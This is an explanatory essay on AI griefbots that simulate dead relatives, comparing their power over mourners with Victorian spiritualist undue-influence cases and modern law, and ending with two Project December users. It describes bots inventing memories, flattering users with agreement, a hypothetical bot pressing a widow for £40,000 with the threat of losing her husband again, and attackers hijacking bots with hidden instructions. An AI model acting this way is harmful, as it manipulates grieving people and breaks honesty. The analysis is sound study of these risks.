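# Simulated Dead Relatives and the Power to Influence the Bereaved

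## What a simulated relative is, and how it could influence someone

A simulated relative is an AI system that talks, writes or appears as a particular dead person whom its user knew. In *Can Digital Ghosts Help Us Heal?* (Scientific American, 2025), the writer describes setting one up to play their father, who had died twelve years earlier, and asking it why he had always been so selfish. It replied, "I did put myself first," and went on to mention a poor family and a war. The writer objected that this was no reason to speak to a wife or a child as if in a street fight. It answered, "It's hard to unlearn things that kept you alive." The writer calls this a fair point and describes glimpsing a different father from the one in the bitter story they usually tell.

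Researchers call such systems griefbots, deadbots, deathbots or generative ghosts. They are usually first-person simulations, which speak as the dead person ("I miss you"), rather than third-person simulations, which speak about the dead person ("she missed you"). The mourner, the bereaved person using the system, often gets it from a provider, the company that runs it. Li and Lan point out in *Remember You* (2026) that, unlike a photograph or a grave, these systems allow two-way conversation.

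Estimates of how many people use simulated relatives vary widely. The Week's *AI griefbots create a computerized afterlife* cites a report in the journal Nature that more than half a dozen platforms sell the service ready-made, and that developers claim millions of users. But *AI Chatbots Let People Keep Dead Loved Ones Alive. Should They?*, a 2026 feature, reports that Justin Harrison, the founder of You, Only Virtual, one of the better-known firms, puts its user base only in the thousands. Developers have a reason to overstate the number. However, specialist firms' figures leave out the many simulations that mourners make with Replika or Character.AI, which are apps for fictional companions, or with ChatGPT or Gemini. The specialist market looks small, but the number of home-made simulations is unknown.

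Most people do not want a simulated relative. Empathy's *Grief in the Age of AI* surveyed more than 6,000 bereaved adults. Nearly a quarter of AI users had turned to AI during a bereavement, but this figure includes any kind of help, such as paperwork. Only 23% were comfortable with AI recreating a loved one's voice. Now Toronto's *Would you talk to an AI version of a loved one* reported that 6% of people in Ontario told the estate-planning company Willful that they would want to keep chatting with a digital version of a loved one. But experts who spoke to the Canadian broadcaster CTV suspect that many people who make a griefbot do not admit it.

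### How someone makes one

The simplest method needs no programming. The user writes a description of the dead person, pastes in some old messages, and tells a general chatbot to answer in character. The chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from billions of words which word is likely to come next. The description comes before the conversation and shifts every prediction towards what that person might say. The simulated father in Scientific American was made from a dozen or so emails and letters and a 100-word description, on a service called Project December. Anthony, a 55-year-old lab technician, paid $30 to simulate a cousin in much the same way on the companion platform Botify, using pictures and remembered details.

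A larger archive requires retrieval, in which software searches the person's letters or messages before each answer for the passages closest to the question. Older systems, such as the Fredbot that futurist Ray Kurzweil made in 2018 from his father's papers, returned only exact quotations. Newer ones use a language model to write a new reply based on the passages.

In fine-tuning, the developer changes the model itself by training it further on the dead person's own writing until it habitually uses that person's turns of phrase. *Generative Ghosts* (Morris and Brubaker, 2024) describes how Eugenia Kuyda took a similar approach, training a neural network on text messages from her friend Roman. Fine-tuning alone gives the model nothing to look up, so it can sound like the person and still get the facts wrong.

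Separate programs produce a simulated relative's voice and face. One learns the sound of a voice from recordings and reads out whatever text it receives, so even a perfect voice is no evidence of who wrote the words. Another animates a photograph. Doug Adams, from Northern California, cloned his mother's voice, including her laugh, from more than 100 of her TikTok videos. Prices run from ¥20 (about $3) for a basic moving avatar in China to thousands of dollars for a custom video avatar, according to *The Making of Digital Ghosts* (Spitale and Germani, 2025).

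Two honest attempts to simulate the same person can also produce different results. Julia Stoyanovich, who directs New York University's Center for Responsible AI, says in NYU Tandon's *Looking for closure, a grandson built a ghost in the machine* that the choices made in combining data from several sources can be quite arbitrary, and that if the process is repeated the next day, the result may be entirely different.

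### What comes from the records and what the model makes up

When the Scientific American writer asked the simulated father how his existence was these days, the reply mentioned "the Parkinson's that plagued my later years". The illness presumably came from the material the writer had supplied, but the phrasing did not. The writer recognised it as the language of thousands of news stories, not of a man born in an Algiers slum in 1927. No record could have supplied the reply's remarks about what being dead is like. The model very probably also composed the line about things that kept you alive, which moved the writer.

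Models make up events as well as phrases. Rebecca Nolan, a Canadian whose father died when she was 14, trained a bot on recordings he had left, and it described a camping trip that she is sure never happened. She says in CTV News' *AI ghosts are a tool of our age* that she kept reminding it to use only the recordings and ended up in a fight with it. Such instructions make invention less likely but can't rule it out, because the model still works by generating likely sentences.

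A generative system's advice matters more for influence than its occasional false memories. Mourners want advice about choices they face now, such as whether to sell the house or marry again, but the archive stops at the death or earlier. A system like Fredbot can offer an old remark that seems to fit, and the mourner can see that it is old. A generative system gives new advice in character, and that advice is the model's guess even if every fact around it comes from real letters.

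### The design choices

Morris, of Google DeepMind, and Brubaker, of the University of Colorado Boulder, use "generative ghost" for a system that produces new content in the character of a dead person. It may also be able to act, for instance by earning money or taking part in a dispute over a will. Morris and Brubaker describe seven choices its makers face.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Provenance | The person creates the ghost while alive (first-party), or somebody else does, with or without permission (third-party) |
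| Deployment timeline | It starts work before the death, for example answering email, or only afterwards |
| Anthropomorphism paradigm | It presents itself as the dead person ("reincarnation") or as a portrait of them ("representation") |
| Multiplicity | One ghost, or several for different audiences |
| Cutoff date | It stays as the person was, or goes on changing: a dead child may remain a child or grow up |
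| Embodiment | A robot or a rich avatar, or just a chatbot |
| Representee | A human being, or an animal such as a family pet |

Morris and Brubaker expect a reincarnation, an evolving character and a physical body to make a mourner more likely to mistake the machine for the dead person. Much of this depends on wording, such as pronouns, tense, the name on the screen, and whether the system may state that it is alive. Multiplicity can also affect influence. Stoyanovich recommends separate versions of a griefbot for separate users to protect private information, so two sisters could get opposite advice from simulations of the same mother. Morris and Brubaker's framework is an analysis, not an experiment, and they present it as a starting point for studies.

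### Leverage

Some months after his mother died, Harrison of You, Only Virtual caught strep throat, and his company's simulation of her kept messaging him about rest and water. "I was getting yelled at," he told ABC News, as Good Morning America reported. Any chatbot can give that advice. Leverage is the extra change in belief or choice that a message produces because it seems to come from the dead relative, compared with the same message from an unnamed chatbot.

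To measure this leverage, a researcher would split similar mourners at random into two groups and give both the same advice. Suppose 20 in 100 follow it when it comes from an unnamed chatbot, and 30 in 100 when it comes from a chatbot imitating their mother. The leverage is then ten percentage points. It could also be zero, or even negative if the imitation is irritating or the real mother was bad with money. Harrison's story includes no comparison, so we can't tell whether he drank more water than he would have anyway.

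A simulated relative's influence has to be compared with that of an ordinary chatbot, rather than with no conversation at all, because people already give weight to what ordinary chatbots tell them. *The Rise of AI Companions*, a May 2026 survey from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, covered Americans who use AI for social, emotional or personal purposes, a group that makes up 27% of adult internet users. Of these, 46% had complete trust or a lot of trust in AI's information and advice, and 59% found it very or moderately helpful in making personal decisions. These self-reports don't show whether AI changed what people decided. Still, a simulated relative that influences a mourner may have no more effect than an ordinary chatbot would.

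Four things could push its effect higher.

Trust may carry over from the living relationship. Someone whose mother gave sound advice for forty years may listen to a simulation of her before it has given any good advice itself. Anthony looked up to his cousin, who was 13 years older, and now talks about dating with the chatbot. Morris and Brubaker foresee mourners relying too heavily on a ghost for decisions large and small, and Spitale and Germani worry about life choices made "because my AI mom said so". If trust is the main cause of this influence, its strength should depend on the subject. A simulated father who had repaired cars for a living would sway his son about a gearbox but hardly at all about a mortgage.

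A mourner's longing for contact would give the simulation influence on any subject, because the mourner wants the conversation to continue and go well. Nolan knew that her father's voice was fake, but she spoke of a "little kernel of hope" that some fraction of him would come back, and once asked the bot whether any part of him was in there. The cartoonist Amy Kurzweil and the philosopher Daniel Story argue that people can treat a chatbot of the dead as they treat a character in a novel, with real feeling and no delusion. Anthony, for example, says he is "just talking to a character". This answers the charge that mourners are deluded, but does less to show that they are safe from influence, because novels change people's minds too.

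The controller, meaning whoever decides what the simulated relative is told to say or be, may also be able to take it away. Morris and Brubaker use the term "second death" for the grief that follows when a ghost ceases to exist, whether because a company fails, a family stops paying or a hacker disables it. In the Elon survey, 24% said they would miss talking to AI about personal matters a lot. They could move to another chatbot, but a mourner whose simulation exists on one company's servers could not continue the relationship elsewhere, so even an unspoken threat to end it could influence what the mourner agrees to.

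Finally, the dead person cannot contradict the machine. Jason Gowin, a comedian in Pennsylvania, made a simulation of himself for his children when he and his wife were seriously ill. KVNU reported that when his son asked it about an old friend called Mark, it could not identify him, but given a few details it produced a story, apparently invented, about getting lost with Mark on a road trip. Gowin is still alive, so his son can ask him whether the story is true. SmarterArticles' *The Dead Did Not Say That* (2026) describes a woman in China whose simulated grandmother brought up a scarf on a windy day. With nobody to ask, she wondered, "Does this memory actually exist and I just forgot," or had the machine invented it?

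All four are plausible, but the evidence for them so far is mostly anecdote and argument. In May 2026, *Designing Conversations with the Dead* (2026) reported that, to its authors' knowledge, no earlier user study had examined hands-on experience with generative ghosts.

### Where the influence comes from

The provider is the most obvious party to use this leverage, since it writes the simulation's standing instructions, sets the price and decides whether the simulation sends messages unprompted. Mary-Frances O'Connor, a psychologist at the University of Arizona who studies grief, sees added risk if companies adopt techniques from social networks, such as having the simulation ask its user not to end a conversation. Spitale and Germani raise the possibility that griefbots could quietly promote products.

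A family member often has as much control, since whoever writes the 100-word description decides whether Father is sorry or defiant. Relatives can also hide the fact that there is a simulation. The Chinese company Super Brain provides replicas of dead people that make phone or video calls, and some of its customers reportedly use them to avoid telling an elderly relative that someone has died.

Outsiders can hijack a simulated relative. Morris and Brubaker describe attackers who alter its code, feed it hidden instructions through the chat window, or take its place and type the answers themselves. They also describe attackers who lock the mourner out until somebody pays a ransom.

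The dead can also leave instructions. Gowin and his wife have uploaded speeches for graduations and weddings they may not live to see, which is an old and gentle form of influence. The same technology would let an abusive husband set up a ghost that goes on abusing his family, and unlike a letter, the ghost could respond to what his widow says.

The remaining source has no controller. Language models have tendencies that nobody planned for the case at hand, and the best known is agreeing with the user. In the Elon survey, 35% said their bot at times agrees with them too much. When Anthony told the chatbot that he was thinking of letting his cousin go, which would mean cancelling the subscription, it replied in a folksy drawl that there might be "a kernel of wisdom" in the idea. The reply was hardly in the provider's interest, and it may have been good advice. But a cousin who had known Anthony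 all his life might have had a reason to agree, and we cannot tell from one exchange whether the chatbot would have approved the opposite plan just as warmly.

From the mourner's side, all five look the same: a message from Mum.

### Persuasion, manipulation and undue influence

Persuasion gives people reasons or evidence that they can weigh for themselves. A simulated mother's message that lists the signs that a sore throat needs a doctor is persuasion, and any influence it has may do her son good. Manipulation bypasses people's judgement by deceiving them or exploiting a weakness. A message saying that she will have to "go away" unless he renews his subscription would clearly be manipulation.

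Some statements are harder to classify, such as a simulated mother telling her son, "I always wanted you to sell the house." If the statement is based on her letters, it is evidence of her wishes, and he may reasonably give it weight. If the model made it up, he is treating a guess as if it came from her, although perhaps no person set out to deceive him.

Undue influence is the legal ground on which a court sets aside a gift, contract or will that somebody obtained by pressure or by abusing trust. A Victorian court applied it in a case about messages supposedly from a dead husband.

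## A widow, a medium and messages from a dead husband: Lyon v Home

Charles Lyon of Wooth Grange in Dorset died in August 1859. Shortly before, he told his wife, Jane, that he believed a change would take place in seven years and that they would meet. She took this to mean that she would die within that time. In July 1866, with the time almost up, she went to a London photographer, Mrs Sims, to have his portrait photographed, and mentioned what he had said. Mrs Sims told her that she did not have to die to meet her husband again, because he would come to her if she became a spiritualist.

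Spiritualists believe that the dead can send messages to the living, usually through a medium, a person with a special gift for receiving them. Lyon had never heard of spiritualists. She read some books that Mrs Sims lent her and wrote to Daniel Dunglas Home, whom Mrs Sims described as the head spiritualist. Within nine months she was suing Home for about £60,000.

The widow gave her account in an affidavit of June 1867, which Home reprinted in *Incidents in My Life* (1872). She had a strong motive to make him look bad, but the two sides agreed on a good deal. The Spectator's *Spiritual Powers* (1868), published the week of the trial, treated it as undisputed that messages from the dead husband had told her to receive Home as her son and settle £700 a year on him.

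### A week of messages

Lyon first called on Home on 3 October 1866, at his rooms in Sloane Street. They sat down at a table and raps came from it almost at once. Home said this was a call for the alphabet. He recited the letters until a rap stopped him at the right one, then began again, until the raps had spelled out "My own beloved Jane I am Charles your own beloved husband". The rest of the message was endearments and contained no request. At some sittings Lyon complained that Home was reciting too fast, and he often replied that he knew beforehand what was coming.

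Home visited Lyon the next day, "Charles" came again, and she gave Home £30 as a subscription to his society, more than she had promised. On about 6 October Home talked of how happy his marriage had been and said he wanted to marry again, preferably an elderly lady. Lyon took this as the start of a proposal and silenced him. The raps returned almost immediately. "Charles" said that he now loved Daniel (Home), who was "to be our son". He asked if she remembered what he had said about a change in seven years, and told her that the change had taken place. She wrote Home a cheque for £50.

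Lyon had already repeated the remark about the seven years to Mrs Sims, who had sent her to Home, and may have told Home too. Even so, it must have sounded to her like proof that her husband was speaking. One true detail can make the claims around it more believable, including the news about adopting Daniel, for which she had no evidence. A simulated relative that draws on a box of real letters can use many more such details.

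On about 8 October Charles told her to make over enough capital to bring Home £700 a year. About two days later, when she had known Home for a week, he took her to the City in a cab. There were raps on the way, and Home told her they showed that the spirits approved of what she was about to do. He had already told her not to use her own bank's stockbrokers, so she signed away stock worth £24,000 through his.

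The events of 6 October come closest to showing how much the supposed messages added to Home's influence over Lyon. She rejected his own suggestion of marriage, but a few minutes later, after messages she took to be from her husband, she accepted Home as her son and gave him £50. The two requests were different, however, and a widow can refuse to marry a man and still be glad to help him. Lyon swore that, apart from his supposed power to reach her husband, she had "no affection or even respect" for Home, but her letters don't fit her oath. The Spectator reported that she called him her dearest Daniel and urged him to eat oysters. She may have grown fond of Home, in which case she gave him some of the money for his own sake.

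### The will and the second £30,000

In early November Home went into what Lyon took for a trance, spoke as Charles, and dictated instructions for her will, which left Home everything. The instructions went to William Wilkinson, Home's friend and solicitor, who witnessed the will with two other friends of Home's. Wilkinson asked Lyon whether she had fully considered the will and understood its effect, and she said she had.

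Home had prepared her for the question. By her account, he explained that somebody might dispute the will after her death, so they must be able to show that she had made it freely and not at the dictation of her husband's spirit. Soon afterwards Charles told her to burn her earlier will. On another visit Home burned all her written records of Charles's messages about business.

In December Charles asked for another £6,000 as a birthday present for Home, which brought the total to £30,000. In January 1867 Lyon signed deeds under which Home would receive a further £30,000 on her death, while she kept the income for life. Charles had asked her to put this investment in Home's name, but she refused and suggested a different arrangement. In February she transferred another £2,290 of stock to Home without any message, and swore that it had "occurred" to her to do so.

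Charles also told her not to sit with any medium but Home, whom one message described as "the best medium on earth". This deprived her of an obvious check, since another medium might have given her messages in which Charles took a different view of Home.

### Home's defence

Home accepted that the messages had come but denied producing them. In his sworn answer, he said that strange physical phenomena had happened around him since childhood, even when he was asleep. He said that he could not summon them and that they had once stopped for a year. He supposed that spirits caused them, and said that he always cautioned people against being misled by apparent communications. He listed the emperors, kings and queens who had seen the phenomena.

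Home said that Lyon had wanted to give him the money. In his account, as The Spectator summarised it, she proposed £1,000 a year, he said he did not like the idea, and she flung her arms round him and told him it should be just as he liked. He described her as extremely robust in body and mind. Her cross-examination supported this description. The Spectator observed in a news item the same week that Home's barrister, Henry Matthews, had brought out her natural shrewdness, and that she was by no means a helpless woman.

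Shrewdness protects people from this kind of influence less than it seems to. Lyon could judge stocks well, and strangers who wanted her money, and still follow an instruction because of who she thought had given it. She haggled over the form of the January deeds but seems not to have questioned whether Charles was there.

A provider could offer much the same defence today, arguing that nobody at the company wrote or could have predicted the sentence that moved the widow. Home had to ask the court to believe in spirits, but the company's claim would often be true, because language models do compose sentences that nobody planned.

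### Who had to prove what

Vice-Chancellor Giffard ruled for Lyon in 1868. A correspondent of the Grey River Argus, a New Zealand newspaper, reported that Home was "to disgorge" the £60,000.

Giffard decided the case on the burden of proof. He held that the relationship between the medium and the widow implied that Home had dominion and influence over her mind, so Home had to prove that she had made the gifts voluntarily and with a full understanding of what she was doing. Home could not prove this. She had taken no advice from anyone independent of him, and the only solicitor involved was his own.

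This mattered more because Lyon was a bad witness. Giffard found that she had sworn to many untrue things, and he would not decide the case on her unsupported word. According to the Argus correspondent, Home's friends had said during the trial that they would proceed against her for perjury if she won, though nothing more came of it. If Lyon had had to prove every séance, she might well have lost. But the Bank of England had records of the stock, and she could produce messages in Home's handwriting. Once the relationship and the gifts were clear, gaps in the evidence counted against Home.

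Giffard also did not need to find out where the raps came from. A medium who believed in every message would have faced the same burden as a fraud, because he too would have received a fortune from a widow who trusted him to pass on her husband's wishes.

The case has two weaknesses as evidence about simulated relatives in general. Lyon believed her dead husband was literally present, whereas some users of simulated relatives, like Anthony, know they are talking to a character. The case is also known only because it went wrong. Other widows presumably heard similar messages and kept their money, but nobody counted them.

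### Later cases

Similar disputes kept reaching the courts. In Grassham v Careless, Sarah Grassham, a widow of 75 from Leeds, sued her paid companion, Jessie Careless, in December 1925 for the return of £500. According to the Christchurch Star's report, *"Spirit's Order" for £500 Gift* (1926), Grassham's lawyer said that at séances an Indian doctor called Dr Morica spoke through Careless and passed on an order from Grassham's dead husband. Grassham was to give Careless £500 because Careless's spirit guides had helped him "to see the light". The two women went to the bank the next day. When Grassham later asked for her bank book, Careless allegedly replied that Mr Grassham had it in the spirit world. Careless told the court that the £500 was an ordinary gift and that she did not believe in spiritualism. The judge remarked that one side or the other was committing perjury, and the report ends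 with the hearing adjourned. In a 1934 case reported as *Spiritualist Sued*, a London judge ordered repayment to a widow who said she had lent money to a spiritualist because she was told that her dead husband consented.

American courts mostly faced the question in disputes over wills. In 1883 the federal Circuit Court for Indiana, in *Thompson v. Hawks and Others*, set aside the will of John Thompson, who had left everything to a medium, Amanda Hawks, and nothing to his only child, George. Thompson received messages from two dead wives and tried to obey even the most trivial, such as an instruction to keep the cow away from the rosebushes. He brought Hawks coffee and delicacies to forward to them. He told several people that his wives had warned him against his son and told him to "do well by" Hawks. The judge found that Thompson's mind was already weak when he came under Hawks's influence,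 and that she had artfully used his belief to turn him against George and get his property.

Courts did not overturn a will merely because the person who made it believed in messages from the dead. A note by Wayland Benjamin, printed with *Thompson v. Hawks*, describes Robinson v. Adams, in which a woman in Maine believed that her dead husband had either dictated her will or approved it. The court upheld the will, reasoning that she could take the messages as her husband's advice and still use her own judgement, and that the will would have been somebody else's only if she had given up her judgement to them. Citing Lyon v Home for comparison, Benjamin wrote that when the medium also inherits, the medium's influence is implied and anyone defending the will must show that it was voluntary.

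In Benjamin's other example, a Wisconsin man took his dead wife's advice on business and inventions, but believed that some spirits were liars. He attributed messages that agreed with his own judgement to reliable spirits and followed them, and ignored the rest as the work of deceivers. The court upheld his will because it found that he had kept his faith completely subordinate to his judgement. His method would give a mourner poor protection against a chatbot. A model that tends to agree with its user would pass the test nearly every time, leaving the mourner more confident in the opinion they already held.

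Michigan cases show how uncertain these disputes could be. In *O'Dell v. Goff* (1907), a trial judge told the jury that it could reject a will if the testator had let advice from the dead replace his own free choice. But in *In Re Saunders' Estate*, a 1926 Michigan Supreme Court case, the trial judge directed the jury to uphold the will of Maria Saunders, a strong-willed and capable woman who had confidence in spirit messages.

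### Influence without spirits

In Morley v Loughnan (1893), the judge had to ask how one person can come to control another's choices over many years, though the case involved no messages from the dead. Henry Morley was the son of a rich businessman and had epilepsy. His father hired William Loughnan as Henry's travelling companion. Loughnan belonged to the Exclusive Brethren, a strict Protestant sect. Morley joined it too, moved in with Loughnan's family and spent most of his last seven years with them. In that time Loughnan received about £140,000 of Morley's money. He also drafted some of Morley's letters, managed his food and medicine, and ended Morley's attachment to a young woman.

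In January 1891 Loughnan went away for a few days. Morley promptly ordered a new will in favour of his brothers and sisters and wrote to an acquaintance that he had no money left. The day after Loughnan came back, Morley asked the acquaintance to burn the letter and told his solicitors to wait. The judge, Mr Justice Wright, thought this change in behaviour strongly suggested that Loughnan had personal ascendancy over Morley. Counterfoils were also missing from both men's cheque books. Wright concluded that Loughnan "took possession, so to speak, of the whole life" of Morley, and ordered him to return the money.

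Morley could at least think differently when his companion was out of the house. A simulated relative on a phone can always be present, so a mourner would have fewer periods away from it, and a court would have fewer chances to compare the mourner's thinking in its presence and absence.

### Undue influence today

English law still recognises both actual and presumed undue influence. According to a case summary in Estates Gazette, they differ only in how a claimant proves them. In either case, the influence must have led to the gift or contract, and the person who made it must not have been exercising an independent will.

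To prove actual undue influence, the claimant must show what the other person did and that it caused the transaction, as Morley's executors did. To establish presumed undue influence, the claimant must prove that the giver trusted or depended on the other person, and that the transaction calls for an explanation because it is too large or too odd for the relationship to account for it. The recipient must then produce evidence that the giver acted freely. The leading modern decision is Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge (2001), in which the House of Lords dealt with wives who had put up their homes as security for their husbands' business debts.

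In some relationships, such as solicitor and client or doctor and patient, the law assumes that one party has influence over the other. In other relationships, the claimant has to prove that trust existed. Bereavement can help to create that trust. In *Hart & anr v Burbidge & ors* (2013), summarised by Law Journals, the judge found no evidence of actual undue influence but did find a relationship of dependence that had developed in the months after a husband's death. The claims succeeded on a presumption of undue influence.

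The usual way to rebut the presumption is to show that the giver had independent advice. The Lords warned in Etridge that this is not conclusive, since a person can fully understand a transaction and still agree to it under someone's influence. Jane Lyon, for example, understood her will, as she told Wilkinson, but she mistakenly believed that her dead husband wanted her to make it.

Wills follow a different rule in England. Courts do not presume undue influence over a will, so anyone who alleges it must prove it. *Parfitt v Lawless* (1872) decided this in the case of a woman who had left most of her property to a priest who was her confessor and lived in her house. Under *Craig v Lamoureux* (1920), the facts must be inconsistent with any other explanation, not merely consistent with undue influence.

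A California statute defines undue influence as excessive persuasion that overcomes a person's free will and leads to an unfair result. The state's courts consider four factors: the victim's vulnerability, the influencer's apparent authority, the influencer's tactics, and the fairness of the outcome. The statute lists emotional distress and isolation as forms of vulnerability, and affection, haste and secrecy among the tactics. An unfair outcome alone does not prove undue influence.

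### A gift to the provider

Suppose Margaret, a 72-year-old widow, pays a company £15 a month to talk to a simulation of her husband, Alan. After eight months of nightly conversations, the simulated Alan tells her that the company is in difficulty, that he is frightened of losing her again, and that £40,000 would keep them together. She sends the company the money.

On the presumed route, Margaret first has to show a relationship of trust. The provider would say that she trusted Alan and hardly thought about the company. Her best answer is Lyon v Home, where Lyon trusted Charles, but Giffard still ordered Home, who controlled her access to Charles, to return the money. The provider could reply that Lyon knew Home and sat beside him, whereas Margaret has never spoken to anyone at the company. A judge could decide this either way, but it would be odd if a company could avoid the rule by keeping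 its staff away from customers.

The next step is easier, because a gift of £40,000 to a business that charges £15 a month plainly calls for an explanation. The monthly fee does not, which leaves a gap. If Alan persuades Margaret to stay subscribed for ten years when she would otherwise have stopped after one, the company gains £1,620 and no single payment looks strange.

The provider would then have to show that she gave the money freely. A box on the screen that says "I have considered this gift carefully" would be weak evidence of this, as Wilkinson's questions were. Having her own solicitor would help the provider's case, but only if the solicitor knew that the request had come from the simulation.

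Margaret could also try to prove actual undue influence, and she would have better evidence than Lyon, who wrote down the early messages from memory. The provider's servers should hold every word that Alan said to her and the instructions that staff gave the model. If staff told the model to ask customers for gifts, the case against the company would be strong. If the model made the request without being told to, actual undue influence would be much harder to prove, but the presumption could still apply. Wright explained in Morley v Loughnan that the presumption rests on public policy and can undo even a gift that the giver made freely.

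### A will for the son

Suppose Ruth has a will dividing her estate equally between her children, Peter and Anna. Peter set up the simulation of their dead father and still has the password. He secretly adds a line to its instructions saying that Father wants Peter to have the house. Over the next few weeks, the simulation repeats this to Ruth several times. Ruth goes to her own solicitor and changes her will. Anna discovers the edit after Ruth's death.

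In England, Anna cannot rely on a presumption, because this is a will. She must prove that Peter's words, in his father's voice, replaced Ruth's own decision. The edit and the conversations would be strong evidence, if Peter has not deleted them. He would answer, much as the court reasoned in Robinson v. Adams, that his mother heard some advice, thought it over and agreed. She may already have been leaning that way.

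Anna would reply that Ruth thought she was weighing her husband's wishes when she was actually weighing Peter's. Fraud, a separate ground for attacking a will, therefore looks like the better argument. The rule in *Tyrrell v Painton* (1894) would help Anna less. It requires those who rely on a will made in suspicious circumstances to prove that the testator knew and approved of its contents, and Ruth knew what her will said.

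Ruth's solicitor would probably not have caught the problem. A careful one would have seen her alone and asked whether Peter had put pressure on her, and she would have honestly said no. Home had to coach Lyon for that conversation, but Peter doesn't have to coach Ruth because she doesn't know he is involved. Independent advice protects a mourner in this position only if the adviser asks whether she has been talking to a simulation and who can edit it.

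California's factors suit both examples rather well, mainly because the second asks about apparent authority.

| Factor | Margaret's gift to the provider | Ruth's will |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | She is grieving and talks to Alan every night, and the company knows both facts | She is grieving, and Peter knows how much she relies on "Father" |
| Apparent authority | The simulation has a husband's authority, which the company supplied | Peter borrows his father's authority and hides his own part |
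| Tactics | Affection, and the threat of a second loss | Secrecy and repetition, with "Father" raising the subject first |
| Fairness of the result | She gives £40,000 and receives nothing new | Anna loses her share of the house |

A Californian court would still have to decide whose authority and tactics these were. They were Peter's in Ruth's case, and the company's in Margaret's if its staff wrote or approved the request. If the model made up the request, the court would have no obvious influencer to judge under the statute.

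### Where the doctrine runs out

Software cannot be a party to a lawsuit and owns nothing it could return, so a claim of undue influence must always be made against a person or company that gained. That person or company need not have done the influencing. Morley's executors also sued Loughnan's two brothers, who had received £10,000 each, and Benjamin's note mentions an American case in which a rector exerted the influence and the legacy went largely to the rector's church.

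The hardest case is one in which nobody controls the advice. Suppose a simulated husband, without being instructed to, tells his widow to give her savings to a donkey sanctuary that knows nothing about him. In Allcard v Skinner (1887), where a woman had given her property to a religious sisterhood, Lord Justice Lindley explained that the law aims to protect people from being forced, tricked or misled by others, not to save them from their own folly. Nobody has tricked this widow, and undue influence was not designed for cases like hers, though she might have another ground, such as mistake.

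Delay is another obstacle. Miss Allcard lost because she had waited too long to sue, and even a prompt claim would have recovered only what the sisterhood had not yet spent. Lyon went to court only after she had stopped believing the messages came from Charles, and a mourner who still talks to a simulation of her husband every evening is unlikely to sue the company that runs it.

A court that finds undue influence can undo a transaction, but it cannot give back months of somebody's time or correct what they have come to believe. If anything is to deal with those harms, it has to be rules written specifically for chatbots, such as China's of 2026. In *Estate of Bishop* (1934), the Supreme Court of California refused to uphold the will of Frank Bishop, who had left most of his estate to a spiritualist, Gertrude Dickson. His sisters' witnesses testified that Dickson and her husband had produced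 messages from his dead wife. The messages told him to make his will in Dickson's favour and urged him to join his wife. He killed himself about ten weeks after writing the will, and the only question before the court was who should have his money.

George Thompson won his father's property in January 1883. His father had died more than five years earlier without taking back the accusations against George in his will.

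## Two mourners who used Project December

Project December, which the game designer Jason Rohrer opened in 2020, is the website behind the simulated father in Scientific American. Mourners set up the conversations themselves, whereas Jane Lyon needed a medium to reach her husband. Two of the site's users became well known, the second after reading about the first. One came away feeling less guilty about being alive, while the other read on her screen that the man she missed was in hell.

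### Joshua Barbeau

Joshua Barbeau was a 33-year-old freelance writer living in a basement apartment in Bradford, Ontario. His girlfriend, Jessica Pereira, had died of liver disease in December 2012, aged 23. He had proposed to her in hospital, when tubes in her throat kept her from answering, and he called her his fiancée with her family's blessing. *The Jessica Simulation* (Fagone, 2021), a San Francisco Chronicle series, describes an exercise from the therapy group Barbeau joined after her death. The therapist asked members to write letters to the dead and trick themselves into believing the letters arrived. Barbeau tried, but he couldn't keep up the illusion.

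At about 3 a.m. on 24 September 2020, Barbeau gave Project December a few of Pereira's old messages and a paragraph that had taken him an hour to write. *The Simulation of Jessica*, Nieman Storyboard's annotated reprint of the series, reports that he wrote in the paragraph that she loved him very much and that he was now talking to her ghost. The software added each new line of the chat, both his and its own, to the text it used to compose the next reply. Barbeau therefore controlled this simulation, and much of what it told him came from what he had written.

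Barbeau knew that he was talking to a program and told it so at the start. About two hours later he was in tears. He explained afterwards that he knew "intellectually" that this was not Jessica, "but your emotions are not an intellectual thing". That night he also typed that he believed she was really there. In his notes to the last chapter of *The Simulation of Jessica*, Fagone (2021) takes this to mean that Barbeau's memory of her was especially alive at that moment.

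The simulation mistakenly called Pereira's youngest sister "our daughter" and invented childhood nicknames. Barbeau corrected it gently, because the mistakes reminded him of Pereira's final illness, when she was easily confused. Errors that usually make a speaker less credible therefore made the simulation a better likeness of her.

Several of the simulation's replies could have affected how he saw his life. It urged him to take care of himself. When he told it he had quarrelled with friends, it replied that he shouldn't stress about other people's decisions, and he relaxed at once. He also mentioned a later girlfriend who had felt overshadowed by Pereira. The simulation called this very rude and said she should have fought harder for him. In fact, she had written letters to Pereira and hung Pereira's photograph on the wall, and after the break-up she told Barbeau that living in Jessica's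 shadow had been like torture. The model's only information about her was the few lines he had typed. It is unknown whether its reply changed his opinion of her.

By March 2021 Barbeau felt calmer, and the guilt he had carried for eight years seemed to be fading. He gave the simulation part of the credit. With Barbeau's permission, Fagone obtained the site's records from Rohrer, and the chat text in them matched the transcripts down to the punctuation, so the conversations did take place. Their effect is harder to establish because Barbeau also talked to Fagone 10 or 12 times during those months about Pereira and the chats, after years in which people had called him morbid for bringing her up. Having a patient listener may have helped him as much as the chatbot did.

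### Christi Angel

Christi Angel, from New York, had been too busy to answer the last text from Cameroun, her first love, who had stayed a close friend. He died in late 2020, leaving a wife. When Angel read about Barbeau, she saw a chance to make amends, according to The Daily Beast's *It's a Terrible Idea to Use AI to Resurrect the Dead*. Her story became known through a documentary by Hans Block and Moritz Riesewieck. Sundance Institute's *Eternal You* (2024), the film's festival page, quotes her motive: "I wanted to see if he was okay."

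Angel is a Christian and ruled out séances, but thought an imitation might be all right. She paid about $10 and filled in a form about Cameroun's age, his character and their relationship. In Christianity Today's *AI Necromancy Impersonates the Dead*, she says the replies used his slang and shortened words. The simulation wrote that it was scared and not used to being dead, and that the place it was in was dark and lonely. She asked what kind of people it had met there, and it answered, "Mostly addicts." When she asked if that was in heaven, it answered, "Nope, in hell."

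She backed away from the computer. Beaty, in *Meet the women reincarnating their loved ones for one last conversation*, an article for The Independent, reports that Angel was scared during this first conversation, turned all the lights back on and looked around for him. Part of her "really felt like it was him". Before she could finish, the simulation wrote that it had only three messages left, and she would have had to buy more credit to go on. (Beaty dates the conversation to 2021, Christianity Today to early 2023.)

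Angel prayed for forgiveness and stopped using the site. She had trouble finding anyone to talk to about it, since most of her friends and relatives found the story creepy and her mother, a Baptist preacher, avoided the subject. About a year later she went back, because she needed to know that Cameroun had "made it over to the other side". She reminded the simulation of what it had written about hell and asked whether it thought it was still there. It replied that it was in a better place now, and she was relieved.

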